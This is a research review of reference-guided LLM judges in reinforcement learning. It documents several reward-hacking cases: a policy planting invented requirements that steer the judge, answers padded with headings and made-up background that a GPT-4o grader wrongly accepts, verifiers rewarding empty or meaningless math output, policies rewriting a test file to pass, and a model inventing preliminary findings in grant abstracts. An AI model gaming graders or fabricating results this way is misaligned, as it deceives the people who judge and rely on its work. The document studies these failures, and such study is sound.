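A policy can influence the reference if the judge writes it after seeing the policy's answer. On the hard prompts in this version of Arena-Hard, the judge must write its own answer, in effect a reference, before comparing the two candidates. One prompt asked for a Python script that takes a screenshot from a video every ten seconds. A policy trained with a pairwise judge supplied a script, then restated the user's request with invented requirements, including two exact headings and the word "done" at the end. GPT-4.1, as the judge, treated these as the user's own requirements. It wrote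 an answer that met them, using practically the same script, and marked down the other candidate for ignoring them. A reference stored before training can't change in this way, though a judge could still mistake the invented requirements for the user's.

### Reference-guided rewards in production models

Developers also use such judges in online reinforcement learning. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the final stage of training for Alibaba's largest Qwen3 models covered more than 20 kinds of tasks and combined three types of reward:

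- Rules check requirements that a program can verify, such as a specified format.
- Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct receives a reference answer for the prompt and scores the policy's response on that basis.
- A reward model trained on human preferences scores responses without a reference.

The report justifies the second type on the grounds that a judge can accept correct answers that a strict rule would reject. It credits the third with making the models more engaging and helpful. It doesn't specify who wrote the references, how many tasks used them, or whether the judge's instructions mention style. The report establishes that Alibaba used a reference-guided judge at scale, but it doesn't separate the effects of the different rewards, so it doesn't show what the policy learned from that judge. Combining several rewards may limit copying, because resembling a reference can raise the reward only on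 tasks that have one.

In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), a reward model checks whether a free-form response matches the expected answer when there is one. For tasks without a definitive answer, such as creative writing, the reward model receives only the question and the response. The reference is therefore used only when it can help check correctness, and the policy has no incentive to imitate it on tasks where style matters most. DeepSeek also trained the reward model on data that included the reasoning behind each reward, to reduce the risk of the policy exploiting it.

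### Direct measurements of copying

Few studies seem to track overlap or the length ratio while a policy trains under a reference-guided judge. Jiang and colleagues measured similarity to the references, but their reward came from keyword and style checks, not from a reference-guided judge.

The closest measurement is in *How2Everything* (2026), which trained models with GRPO for 1,000 steps on how-to procedures mined from the web. The reward combined a judge's score, a check on the format of the answer's steps, and a term that kept the answer's length near the reference's. With the length term, the policies' answers stayed about as long as the references. Without it, they grew to as much as 1.34 to 1.53 times the references' length, and the benchmark scores rose, which the paper attributes to length gaming.

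The ratio of about 1 in the first case is not evidence that the judge encouraged copying, because a separate reward was given for matching the references' length. Without that reward, the policies wrote longer answers than the references, which looks more like exploiting a judge's preference for long answers than like copying. How far the result applies to reference-guided judges depends on how much this judge, How2Judge, relies on a reference when it scores. The trained models' gains persisted when GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the same answers, but those judges may also favor length. The ratio also does not measure whether the policies copied the references' phrasing or layout.

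Two of Shi and colleagues' policies would allow a more direct test because they differ only in whether the judge saw the reference. If the policy trained with the reference were consistently closer to DeepSeek-V3's style on prompts that both answer correctly, the judge's rewards would have led it to copy. If the two were equally close in style but the policy trained with the reference answered more prompts correctly, the reference would have improved the judge's choices without making the policy imitate DeepSeek-V3 more than it already did after SFT.

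## Short-answer judges that accepted wrong answers

A gold answer such as a name or a date has almost no style for a policy to copy, unlike a reference of several paragraphs. Some policies have still learned to earn rewards with wrong answers, even though the judge had the gold answer in its prompt. In one case, 40 of the 47 answers that the judge marked correct did not contain the gold answer.

### Little style to copy

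Typical reference answers are "Michio Sugeno" and "October 23, 2018", both from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions written to test language models (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). A policy that imitated such references would reply with only a name or date. Its answers would be shorter, but this would do little harm because a wrong name on its own is easy to reject.

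The judge's prompt contains the question, the gold answer and the policy's answer, and the policy controls only the last. If a wrong answer earns a reward even though the gold answer is right, the judge must have misread the policy's text. The policy can write text of any length and form, so it has many ways to cause a misreading. An exact-match program can't be exploited this way, but it rejects many correct answers.

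### One run out of 16

Su's blog post *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a failure that appeared by accident during research on teaching models to decline unanswerable questions. Four models were each trained on four mixtures of rewards, for a total of 16 GRPO runs. One mixture contained only mathematics problems, and another contained only HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The other two combined mathematics problems and HotpotQA with unanswerable questions.

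GPT-4o graded the HotpotQA answers against the gold answers, using the grading prompt from SimpleQA (Wei and colleagues). An answer marked correct received a reward of 1, and any other answer received 0. Su also tracked the policies' progress on SimpleQA Verified (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions. The policies never trained on these questions, but GPT-4o graded them too, so a policy that had learned to mislead GPT-4o could score well on both sets.

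Fifteen of the sixteen runs looked normal. In the other, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA. Its SimpleQA score stayed near 5% for about 400 steps, then rose to about 95% within a few hundred more. Its HotpotQA score rose from about 30% to about 95% over the same period. A model with four billion parameters could not have learned that many obscure facts from questions about other subjects.

Su then checked whether each answer contained the gold answer or its significant words. The table shows the results for a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training. The last column shows what share of the answers judged correct failed this check.

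| Policy | Contains the gold answer | Judged correct | Judged correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, starting model | 8.0% | 5.3% | 12% |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed rewards | 10.0% | 4.7% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA only | 6.7% | 31.3% | 85% |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA only | 4.0% | 4.0% | 33% |

The judge accepted 8 answers from the starting model and 47 from the policy trained on HotpotQA alone, while the number containing the gold answer fell from 12 to 10. Checking for the gold answer therefore gave no evidence that the policy had learned anything about the subject matter. On HotpotQA, the judge accepted 50.7% of the policy's answers, but only 16.0% contained the gold answer.

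The check misses correct answers that are worded differently from the reference, and it passes answers that mention the right name only to reject it. But only one of the starting model's eight accepted answers failed the check, so differences in wording can hardly explain 40 failures out of 47. The check takes little enough compute to run at every checkpoint. It works because the gold answers are short, and it would be useless for a reference of several paragraphs.

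The policy's answers became much longer and more heavily formatted. On HotpotQA, 59% contained headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% contained a section of invented background, compared with at most 13%. The policy was exploiting the judge, because its answers moved away from the gold answers in length and form without becoming more accurate. Training with a language model as the judge often makes answers longer. *RLAR* (2026), for instance, reports that models trained with GPT-5 as the judge wrote outputs 30% longer than models whose rewards came partly from fixed rules.

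The training curve for this run shows about 95% on SimpleQA, but the sample from the end of training shows 31.3%. Su calls the sample a cleaner snapshot and doesn't explain the gap. The behavior may have partly faded late in training, or the two evaluations may have used different settings. The check for gold answers covers only the final sample, so the number of wrong answers behind the 95% is unknown. All of this evidence comes from one blog post about one run.

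### Did the formatting win over the judge?

To test whether the formatting had caused the high scores, Su had GPT-4o add headings, bullet points and structure to the policies' answers without changing their content. GPT-4o then graded the new versions. In a second test, a stronger model, which the post labels "GPT-5 (o3)", did the rewriting.

| Policy (all Qwen3-4B) | Questions | Original answers | Rewritten by GPT-4o | Rewritten by the stronger model |
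|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Mathematics only | SimpleQA | 3.3% | 14.7% | – |
| Mixed rewards | SimpleQA | 4.7% | 16.7% | 22.0% |
| HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Starting model | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Mixed rewards | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| HotpotQA only | HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

GPT-4o's rewriting raised the normal policies' scores by 7 to 13 points. Su concludes that GPT-4o generally favors structured answers and that the exploiting policy gained little because its format already suited the judge.

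But the rewriting model, GPT-4o, may also have added knowledge. According to Haas and colleagues, it can answer 34.4% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified by itself, or about 52 in a sample of 150. The starting model's score rose by 12 points, or 18 answers. GPT-4o could have produced that whole gain by correcting roughly two in five of the answers that it could give and the policy could not. It was told to leave the answers alone, but a model that rewrites "born in 1894" under a new heading may well write 1896 if that is the year it has learned. The post doesn't report searching the rewritten answers for the gold answers, which would have shown how often this happened.

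Two details in the table support this suspicion. The normal policies gained more from the stronger model, and both o3 and GPT-5 can answer about half of these questions. GPT-4o's rewriting also added 10 points to the exploiting policy's SimpleQA score, although the post's text says this policy barely moved. More formatting should not have helped if the policy's format was already the best for the judge.

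Added knowledge also can't fully explain the results, because it should have raised all four of the exploiting policy's scores, and three fell. The drops are small (two to eight answers out of 150), but they would make sense if the rewriting corrected some answers and removed features that had misled the judge from others. A cleaner test would use a simple program to strip the headings and bullet points from the exploiting policy's answers. The program can't add facts, so any fall in the score would come from the lost formatting.

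### The judge's instructions

Wei and colleagues instructed the judge to mark an answer correct only if it fully contains the important information in the gold answer and contradicts none of it. The prompt did not ask for structure or detail. Nearly all of the 40 suspicious answers should have failed under these rules, so the judge was misapplying its instructions, unlike a judge told to prefer answers that resemble the reference.

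Wei and colleagues had checked this judge informally and disagreed with it on only 2 of 300 grades. However, the answers they read came from models that had not trained against the judge, and the sample answers in the prompt are at most a few sentences long. Haas and colleagues later had the judge grade each answer ten times with a lot of randomness, then read the answers whose grades varied most. Some of these gave a correct answer surrounded by extra information. They revised the prompt to instruct the judge to consider only the part that directly answers the question, but the training run used the original prompt.

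Repeated grading would not have exposed the exploiting policy. When Su had GPT-4o grade the policy's SimpleQA answers five more times, the share judged correct stayed between 32% and 34%. Across both question sets, 95% to 97% of the answers received the same grade every time. Errors this consistent don't cancel out over many GRPO groups the way random errors partly do.

Su then replaced the long prompt with a five-line one that tells the judge to check only whether the two answers mean the same, and reports no further reward hacking in many later runs. Su also lowered the judge's temperature, which controls the randomness of its verdicts, from 0.5 to 0, cut its output limit from ten tokens to four, and reduced the number of grades from three to two. Any or none of these changes could have helped. Only one of the 12 HotpotQA runs had failed under the old judge. If each run had a one-in-12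 chance of failing, there would be about a 35% chance of no failures in another 12 runs with the old judge. Without the number of later runs, or a repeat of the failing configuration under both judges, the absence of new failures is weak evidence that the new judge fixed the problem.

### A verifier that improved on tests and failed in training

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, observed a similar failure in mathematics and compared several judges under the same conditions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems with short reference answers. A rule-based verifier first graded each answer by checking whether it was mathematically equal to the reference. In some runs, a small language model then rechecked the answers it rejected, in case they were correct but written differently.

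They used two versions of this second verifier. One was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B without further training. The other was the same model after they fine-tuned it on about 20,000 of its own verdicts, keeping only those that agreed with GPT-4o's. Both write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o independently grade answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. The first columns of the table show how the verifiers did beforehand on DeepScaleR answers that the program had rejected. Precision is the share of accepted answers that were correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepted. The benchmark score is the average over six mathematics tests at each run's best checkpoint.

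| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Best benchmark score | Reward compared with GPT-4o's check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program only | – | – | 55.0 | close throughout |
| Program and untrained model | 0.70 | 0.50 | 57.3 | close throughout |
| Program and fine-tuned model | 0.69 | 0.58 | 55.6 | far apart after about 450 iterations |

With the fine-tuned verifier, the reward rose sharply after about 450 iterations, while grades from GPT-4o fell steeply and benchmark accuracy collapsed. The score of 55.6 doesn't reflect the collapse because it comes from the best checkpoint. The answers that earned these rewards contained no solution. Some were almost empty, and others were long stretches of meaningless text.

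GPT-4o is a credible check here, even though it accepted wrong answers from a policy in the HotpotQA run. The policy in this run never trained against GPT-4o. Two people graded 1,000 ordinary answers, and their grades agreed closely with GPT-4o's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93). The benchmarks, which have exact answers, also showed the same decline.

The failure recurred on other data. On a second set of mathematics problems, the reward and GPT-4o's grades diverged at about step 400. On general science questions, they diverged after about 200 steps, and the policy's best score on the science test GPQA-Diamond was 35.9%, slightly below the starting model's 36.4%. Training with the program alone raised that score to 41.4%.

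The fine-tuned verifier was better but easier to exploit, and the test figures suggest this was because fine-tuning had mainly made it more lenient. For every 100 correct answers that the program had rejected, the untrained model accepted 50, along with about 21 wrong answers. The fine-tuned model accepted 58 of the correct answers, as intended, but also about 26 wrong ones.

The comparison is confounded, however, because the fine-tuned verifier's prompt included the question, while the untrained one's contained only the two answers. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that leaving out the question makes judges considerably harder to fool, so part of the difference may come from the prompt. The paper also reports a run that collapsed with a judge that had not been fine-tuned for grading, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which kept accepting answers of fewer than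 30 tokens that contained no solution.

Fine-tuning a verifier doesn't always cause the problem. Huang and colleagues ran the same training with xVerify, which other researchers had fine-tuned to give a verdict without writing any reasoning. The reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's check throughout. They suggest that verifiers that don't write out reasoning are harder to manipulate, because an answer can steer written reasoning toward the wrong verdict. But the GPT-4o judge in the HotpotQA run also gave only a single letter, and the policy still exploited it. xVerify's training data may matter more than the form of its output.

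### Which weaknesses a policy finds

The untrained verifier also accepted wrong answers. When Huang and colleagues gave it 13 kinds of worthless answers to 471 problems, it accepted more than 20% of several kinds. They suspect their policy was not strong enough to exploit this.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested another explanation with the same two verifiers and five others. A policy can learn to use a worthless pattern only if it sometimes writes it and the judge sometimes accepts it. They therefore multiply the two rates by the number of answers per training step:

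exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

Exposure is the expected number of undeserved rewards per step that a pattern earns at the start of training. The fine-tuned verifier accepted one of the patterns 63% of the time, and the untrained verifier accepted it 13% of the time. With 256 answers per step, if that pattern made up 4% of the answers, it would earn about 6.5 undeserved rewards per step from the fine-tuned verifier and about 1.3 from the untrained one. In the main experiments, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold.

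On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the untrained verifier in one of three. Across all judges, 12 of the main runs ended with the policy exploiting the judge. In all 12, the first pattern the policy adopted was the one with the highest exposure, but in only six was it also the pattern that the judge accepted most often.

Policies never exploited the judge on easy problems. When most answers in a group are correct, an accepted wrong answer scores barely above the group's average. On a hard problem, it may be the only answer in the group that gets any reward, so GRPO gives it a much larger advantage, about 2.6 times as large as on easy problems in these experiments. A policy is therefore most likely to learn to mislead the judge on problems it can't solve.

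The experiments used a single 1.5-billion-parameter policy. It almost never produced the patterns on its own (19 times in about 175,000 answers), so Lyu and colleagues first used SFT to teach it to write them. Their results show which weakness a policy trained this way exploits first, but not how often the patterns would arise without that training.

Only one of Su's 16 runs failed, perhaps partly because the other runs gave the policy fewer chances to be rewarded for the exploited style. Headings and bullet points are common in language models' answers, so a policy doesn't need a lucky sample to discover them. In the runs with mixed rewards, HotpotQA supplied less than half of the training questions, so a style that misled the judge would have earned rewards more slowly. But Qwen3-8B also trained on HotpotQA alone and didn't fail. The post doesn't report how often each starting model wrote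 in the exploited style or how often GPT-4o accepted a wrong answer because of it, and both figures would be needed to explain that difference.

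## Judges that reward being mistaken for the reference

In most of the experiments so far, developers wanted correct or helpful answers and used closeness to the reference only as a means to get them. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, reward only resemblance to the reference. A judge learns to tell reference answers from the policy's answers, and the policy is rewarded when the judge mistakes its answer for a reference. Their method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), taught a small model to multiply about as well as an exact verifier did. It also taught a larger model to write grant proposals that report experiments it had no information about.

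### One round of the contest

RAL builds on generative adversarial networks, a 2014 method in which one network produces samples and another learns to tell them apart from real ones.

1. The policy writes several answers to each prompt (eight in the multiplication runs), each after some written reasoning.
2. The judge receives the prompt and one answer, without the reasoning, and returns A for a reference or B for a generated answer. The reward is the probability it gives to A. Answers in the wrong format get zero.
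3. GRPO makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.
4. The judge trains on the same prompts, with the stored references labeled A and the policy's answers labeled B.

The judge never has the reference beside the answer it is scoring. It knows the references only from its own training.

A judge that is always right would give every generated answer a probability near zero, so the policy would learn little. Bou and colleagues therefore skip most of the judge's updates while its recent accuracy is above a threshold of 75% or 90%, depending on the task.

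### Why a matched cue stops paying

If the judge trains on equal numbers of references and generated answers, the best possible judge gives an answer the probability

D = p(ref) / (p(ref) + p(policy))

where p(ref) is how often that answer occurs among references for the prompt and p(policy) is how often the policy writes it. Suppose that 60% of the references open with "In summary", and that nothing else distinguishes them from the policy's answers. The reward for using the phrase then depends on how often the policy already uses it.

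| Policy's answers with the phrase | Reward with the phrase | Reward without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.80 |

At first, using the phrase raises the reward a lot. Once the policy uses it as often as the references do, it adds no further reward, and using it more often than that lowers the reward. A frozen judge that scored the phrase highly would keep rewarding it however common it became.

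*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) proves a matching result for judges trained on pairs of answers. The ideal score is log(p(ref) / p(policy)) plus a constant shared by all answers to a prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so the constant has no effect.

Bou and colleagues argue that this turns the contest into a curriculum. Once the policy has matched the references' length, layout and stock phrases, the judge can no longer use those features to tell the two apart. It can then improve only by finding deeper differences, such as errors, and how deep those differences are depends on the judge's ability.

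Under this argument, the policy still has to copy every superficial feature of the reference that the judge can detect, but it gains nothing by exaggerating those features. If training works as intended, the policy eventually stops exploiting the judge but keeps mimicking the reference.

### Questions with one right answer

Complete mimicry is harmless when only one answer is correct, because the policy can then match the reference only by being right. Every reference for the question is the correct answer, so a wrong answer has p(ref) = 0 and the ideal judge gives it a reward of 0. If the policy is right with probability p, the correct answer gets a reward of 1/(1 + p), which falls from nearly 1 to 0.5 as the policy improves. A correct answer therefore always gets at least 0.5 more than a wrong one.

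Bou and colleagues tested this on three tasks with exact verifiers, which they used only for evaluation. In the first, the policy multiplies two four-digit numbers. In Countdown-Code, it combines three or four numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target, and writes the expression into a small program. In the third, it works out a molecule's chemical formula from SMILES, a text notation for molecular structure. The policies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and the smallest judge for each task was the same size as the policy.

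| Training | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | Chemical formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the references | 0.005 | 0.449 | 0.945 |
| Exact verifier | 0.938 | 0.858 | 0.679 |
| Exact verifier × judge | 0.925 | 0.854 | 0.776 |
| RAL, smallest judge | 0.861 (0.6B) | 0.718 (1.7B) | 0.773 (8B) |
| RAL, larger judge | 0.949 (4B) | 0.878 (32B) | 0.816 (32B) |

The first and last columns show accuracy. The Countdown-Code column shows average reward, which includes 0.2 for each readable program that fails, so the share of correct answers is probably somewhat lower.

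With the larger judges, RAL matched the exact verifier on multiplication and Countdown-Code. Its small leads there are within the margins of error, about 0.02 on each score, and RAL also trained for longer. On chemical formulas, it did clearly better than the verifier. Bou and colleagues suggest this is because the verifier gives no signal when all answers in a group are wrong, while the judge can still rank the less wrong ones higher.

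The SFT scores are a poor measure of what imitation can achieve. The references contain no working, and the SFT models had to answer without any, while the other policies could reason first. The score of 0.005 mainly shows that a small model can't multiply four-digit numbers in one step. On chemical formulas, which apparently need less working, SFT beat every other method.

It is also unclear how a judge recognizes a correct product when it returns only one letter and shows no working. It could begin with simple checks, such as the number of digits or the last digit. Judges' scores did fall as the relative error of the answers grew, and more strongly for larger judges. The judge may also have memorized products, since 3,000 steps with 128 prompts each would take it through the 20,000 references up to 19 times. The policy's accuracy on new questions is real in either case, but a judge that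 had memorized the answers would be acting as an answer key.

The judge had more information than the paper's title suggests. The judge's prompt for multiplication describes the references as exact products, and its prompt for Countdown-Code lists the rules for a valid solution. For these two tasks, the judge therefore had a written definition of correctness and had to learn to apply it. The prompt for chemical formulas contains only the task and the candidate answer, so that result is better evidence that a judge can infer correctness from examples.

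### What the judge has to be able to check

The smallest judges did worst on all three tasks. On Countdown-Code, policies trained with small judges stopped improving or got worse, and the run that matched the verifier used a judge about 19 times the size of the policy.

In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) train one model as both policy and judge, using a method called RARO. The judge receives an expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question, in unknown order, and has to pick the expert's or declare a tie. Without the tie option, the judge would have to guess between equally good answers, which would make the reward noisy.

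On a version of Countdown, RARO reached 54.4% accuracy, close to the 57.7% reached with an exact verifier and above the 40.7% reached with SFT. On DeepMath, a set of general mathematics problems, RARO raised a 7B model from 44.2% to 57.5%, but an exact verifier raised it to 66.2%. A judge no stronger than the policy misses more errors on DeepMath because checking an answer often means solving the problem, while checking a Countdown solution takes a few additions and multiplications.

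Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to fix bugs in Python programs, using human programmers' fixes as references. When the only reward was the co-trained judge's probability that a person had written the fix, the policy learned to make small edits, as people do, but its accuracy didn't improve. They conclude that the style of an edit is easier to imitate than its correctness. The size of an edit is visible in the text, whereas deciding whether a program works means tracing what it does.

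They found the same on Countdown-Code, where judge-only training hardly improved accuracy, which conflicts with Bou and colleagues' result on nearly the same task. Their judge was a copy of a 3B policy, much smaller than 32B, but size can't be the whole explanation because RAL reached 0.718 with a 1.7B judge. The list of rules in that judge's prompt may explain the difference, as may the format of its input, which contained only the expression and a note on whether the policy had altered the test.

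The method that Damani and colleagues recommend, VARL, multiplies the two signals:

reward = (1 if the answer passes the exact check, otherwise 0) × D

VARL gives no reward to a wrong answer, however human it looks, so resemblance affects the reward only among answers that pass. It raised bug-fixing accuracy from 50% to 65% with edits about as small as the human ones, while a policy trained on the tests alone rewrote whole programs.

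Rewarding resemblance to the references can also compensate for a faulty check. In their version of Countdown-Code, the policy could pass by rewriting the test file, and 10% of the references did so. After SFT on these references, every policy trained on the check alone cheated in more than 96% of its answers, even with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. With VARL, the rate was 1%. Cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell, presumably because the judge had learned that an altered test file usually came from the policy.

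### Frozen and co-trained judges

A co-trained judge can correct its mistakes as the policy begins to exploit them. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared frozen and co-trained judges in training Qwen and Llama models to answer like GPT-5-Chat, the OpenAI model that wrote the references. In the frozen version, the policy went through SFT, the judge trained for two passes on that policy's answers, and the judge's weights then stayed fixed during reinforcement learning. After about 300 steps, the policy was exploiting the judge with answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the references. With the co-trained judge, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

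The co-trained judge also led to less copying of words than SFT did. For the 14B model, the SFT policy shared more word sequences with GPT-5-Chat's answers than the judge-trained policy did, yet GPT-4o scored the SFT policy lower. In almost every human comparison, people preferred the judge-trained policy more than half the time and the alternative less than 30% of the time. Ye and colleagues infer that a policy memorizes local phrasing from SFT but learns the teacher's overall style from the judge. Imitating a better model's overall style and substance can improve a policy, and these human preferences are some evidence that it did here.

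Bou and colleagues saw a stranger failure with a frozen judge. They prompted Qwen3-8B, the policy, to write a plausible research abstract but didn't name a field. The references were 5,000 medical and biomedical abstracts, so the reward was the policy's only information about the field. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to pick the real abstract from a pair containing a generated one and a randomly chosen real one. Its prompt stated that the real abstracts were medical and biomedical.

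The policy's reward rose steadily, but by step 2,000 the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters were the topic of 125 of 128 abstracts. The wording varied, but the shared topic belongs to environmental toxicology, which is outside the target field. Two printed examples earned the full reward, though one lists the gill as part of the digestive gland. As with the verifier that accepted meaningless mathematics answers, a rising score from a frozen judge did not mean the policy was doing what the developers wanted.

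With a co-trained Qwen3-14B judge, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical, and the variety of topics fell at first but recovered to about its starting level. The formula for D explains why the oyster theme could not have lasted. If a theme fills 98% of the policy's answers and 0.1% of the references, the ideal judge gives an answer on that theme a probability of about 0.001 of being the reference.

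This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing the judge. The two judges were different models, and only the co-trained one had trained on the references. The frozen judge compared pairs and gave rewards of 0 or 1, while the co-trained judge scored single abstracts on a continuous scale. Ye and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that freezing itself causes problems. The oyster case does show that a policy can exploit a judge even when the prompt includes a real example and a correct description of the field.

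A judge can also learn to score resemblance before it is used to reward a policy. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents POLAR, a reward model that scores an answer by comparing it with a reference. In pre-training, POLAR learns to score two answers from the same language model higher than two from different models. It then learns from sets of three answers ranked by people to score the best and second-best as closer than the best and worst. With POLAR as the reward, Llama-3.1-8B's average on 20 benchmarks rose from 47.4% to 56.3%, and Qwen2.5-32B's from 64.5% to 70.5%.

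This kind of pre-training teaches the judge to recognize who wrote a text, and style is an easy clue. The human rankings are meant to redirect the judge toward quality. The benchmark gains suggest real improvement, but they don't measure how much the policies also adopted the references' style.

### Judges that forget

A co-trained judge that trains only on the policy's latest answers can forget earlier tricks. Cai and colleagues observed their policy cycling through a fixed set of strategies to fool the judge, so they drew half of the judge's training examples from a store of all past answers. Without that store, a 1.5B model's accuracy on DeepMath was 35.4%, compared with 41.3% with it.

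Ma and colleagues describe how such forgetting happens. Suppose a policy used to invent facts but now mostly refuses to answer. The judge's latest examples are all refusals, so its training no longer covers rejecting invented facts, and the policy can start inventing them again. In their experiments, which also used GPT-5-Chat's answers as references, replacing half of the judge's latest examples with older ones raised average results by 1 to 2 percentage points. The judge's accuracy fell below chance once during training instead of six times.

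Cycles can also form around superficial cues, which, according to the curriculum argument, should fade. When Damani and colleagues trained a policy to write stories, a judge that read the full stories relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories swung between longer and shorter. Training became steadier when the developers removed this cue themselves, by having another model first reduce each story to a short description of its plot, style and tone. Cai and colleagues report similar swings in reward when their policy wrote poetry, and haven't solved the problem.

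### Grant abstracts with invented findings

The hardest test of RAL had no verifier. The policy, Qwen3-32B, received the title of a grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and wrote its abstract. The judge, Qwen3-235B-A22B, learned from about 20,000 titles and abstracts of projects funded in the 2026 fiscal year. To keep the rewards steadier, Bou and colleagues gave the judge a store of past answers and smoothed the changes in its weights.

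The evaluators were five language models and people who had a biomedical PhD or were studying for one. They were given a title with two abstracts, one real and one generated, and had to pick the generated one. The table shows how often they picked the real abstract by mistake. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

| Writer of the generated abstract | Human experts | Language models |
|---|---|---|
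| Qwen3-32B, before training | 44% | at most 4% |
| Qwen3-32B, SFT | – | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, RAL | 55% | 35% |

After RAL, the experts could not tell the abstracts apart. But they had found it difficult before training too, and the 55% has a margin of error of nine points. If the 44% is about as uncertain, the difference could be chance. The increase among the language models is much too large to be chance, so the policy's abstracts clearly came to resemble the references more closely.

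Bou and colleagues report that later abstracts had more coherent arguments, with hypotheses that followed from preliminary findings and experiments designed to test them. The policy had no preliminary findings. For a title about a nanomedicine for acute kidney injury, it wrote that "our preliminary studies demonstrated" a greater benefit in mice than the most advanced drug candidate. The real proposal describes particles made of tellurium and caffeic acid, which its author had tested in mice with a different type of kidney injury. For a title about restoring aged stem cells, the policy claimed to have discovered that the protein Zfp335 is essential to young ones. The real proposal doesn't mention Zfp335 and presents the search for such proteins as future work. Both generated abstracts fooled all five language models and most of the experts who read them.

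RAL rewards such inventions directly. Suppose that 70% of real abstracts report preliminary findings and 20% of the policy's do. The ideal judge then scores an abstract with findings at 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, and one without them at 0.3/1.1, or 0.27. If the policy wrote that it had no data, the judge could more easily tell its abstract from a real one.

More training or a larger judge would not remove this incentive. A grant's title doesn't determine what happened in the applicant's laboratory, so a judge that sees only the title and the abstract can reject implausible findings but can't distinguish true ones from plausible inventions. In multiplication, a capable judge can detect any error because the two numbers in the prompt determine the answer. Rewarding resemblance to the reference therefore favors true answers only where the judge's input contains enough to check them.

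The policy followed its prompt, which asked for a "scientifically plausible" abstract, and nobody outside the test mistook its findings for real data. SFT on the same pairs would also teach a model to write findings it can't know. But an applicant who used such a policy to draft a real proposal would have to find and delete results that even specialists took for genuine.

The evaluation measures how often the abstracts fool people. Like the reward, this measures resemblance, so it is not an independent check of quality and can't show whether the abstracts improved in any other respect. The experts were not asked whether the proposed research was sound or worth funding.

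Bou and colleagues name the missing information as a limitation and propose giving real research results to both the policy and the judge. The findings in the references would then agree with those results, so the judge could learn to recognize an abstract that contradicted them as generated and give it a low reward. Bou and colleagues have not tested this. The judge would have to notice when a number or claim doesn't match the data, which is harder than recognizing the style of a grant proposal. The supplied results would also have to cover nearly everything the real abstracts report, because the policy would still earn a higher reward by inventing whatever was left out.
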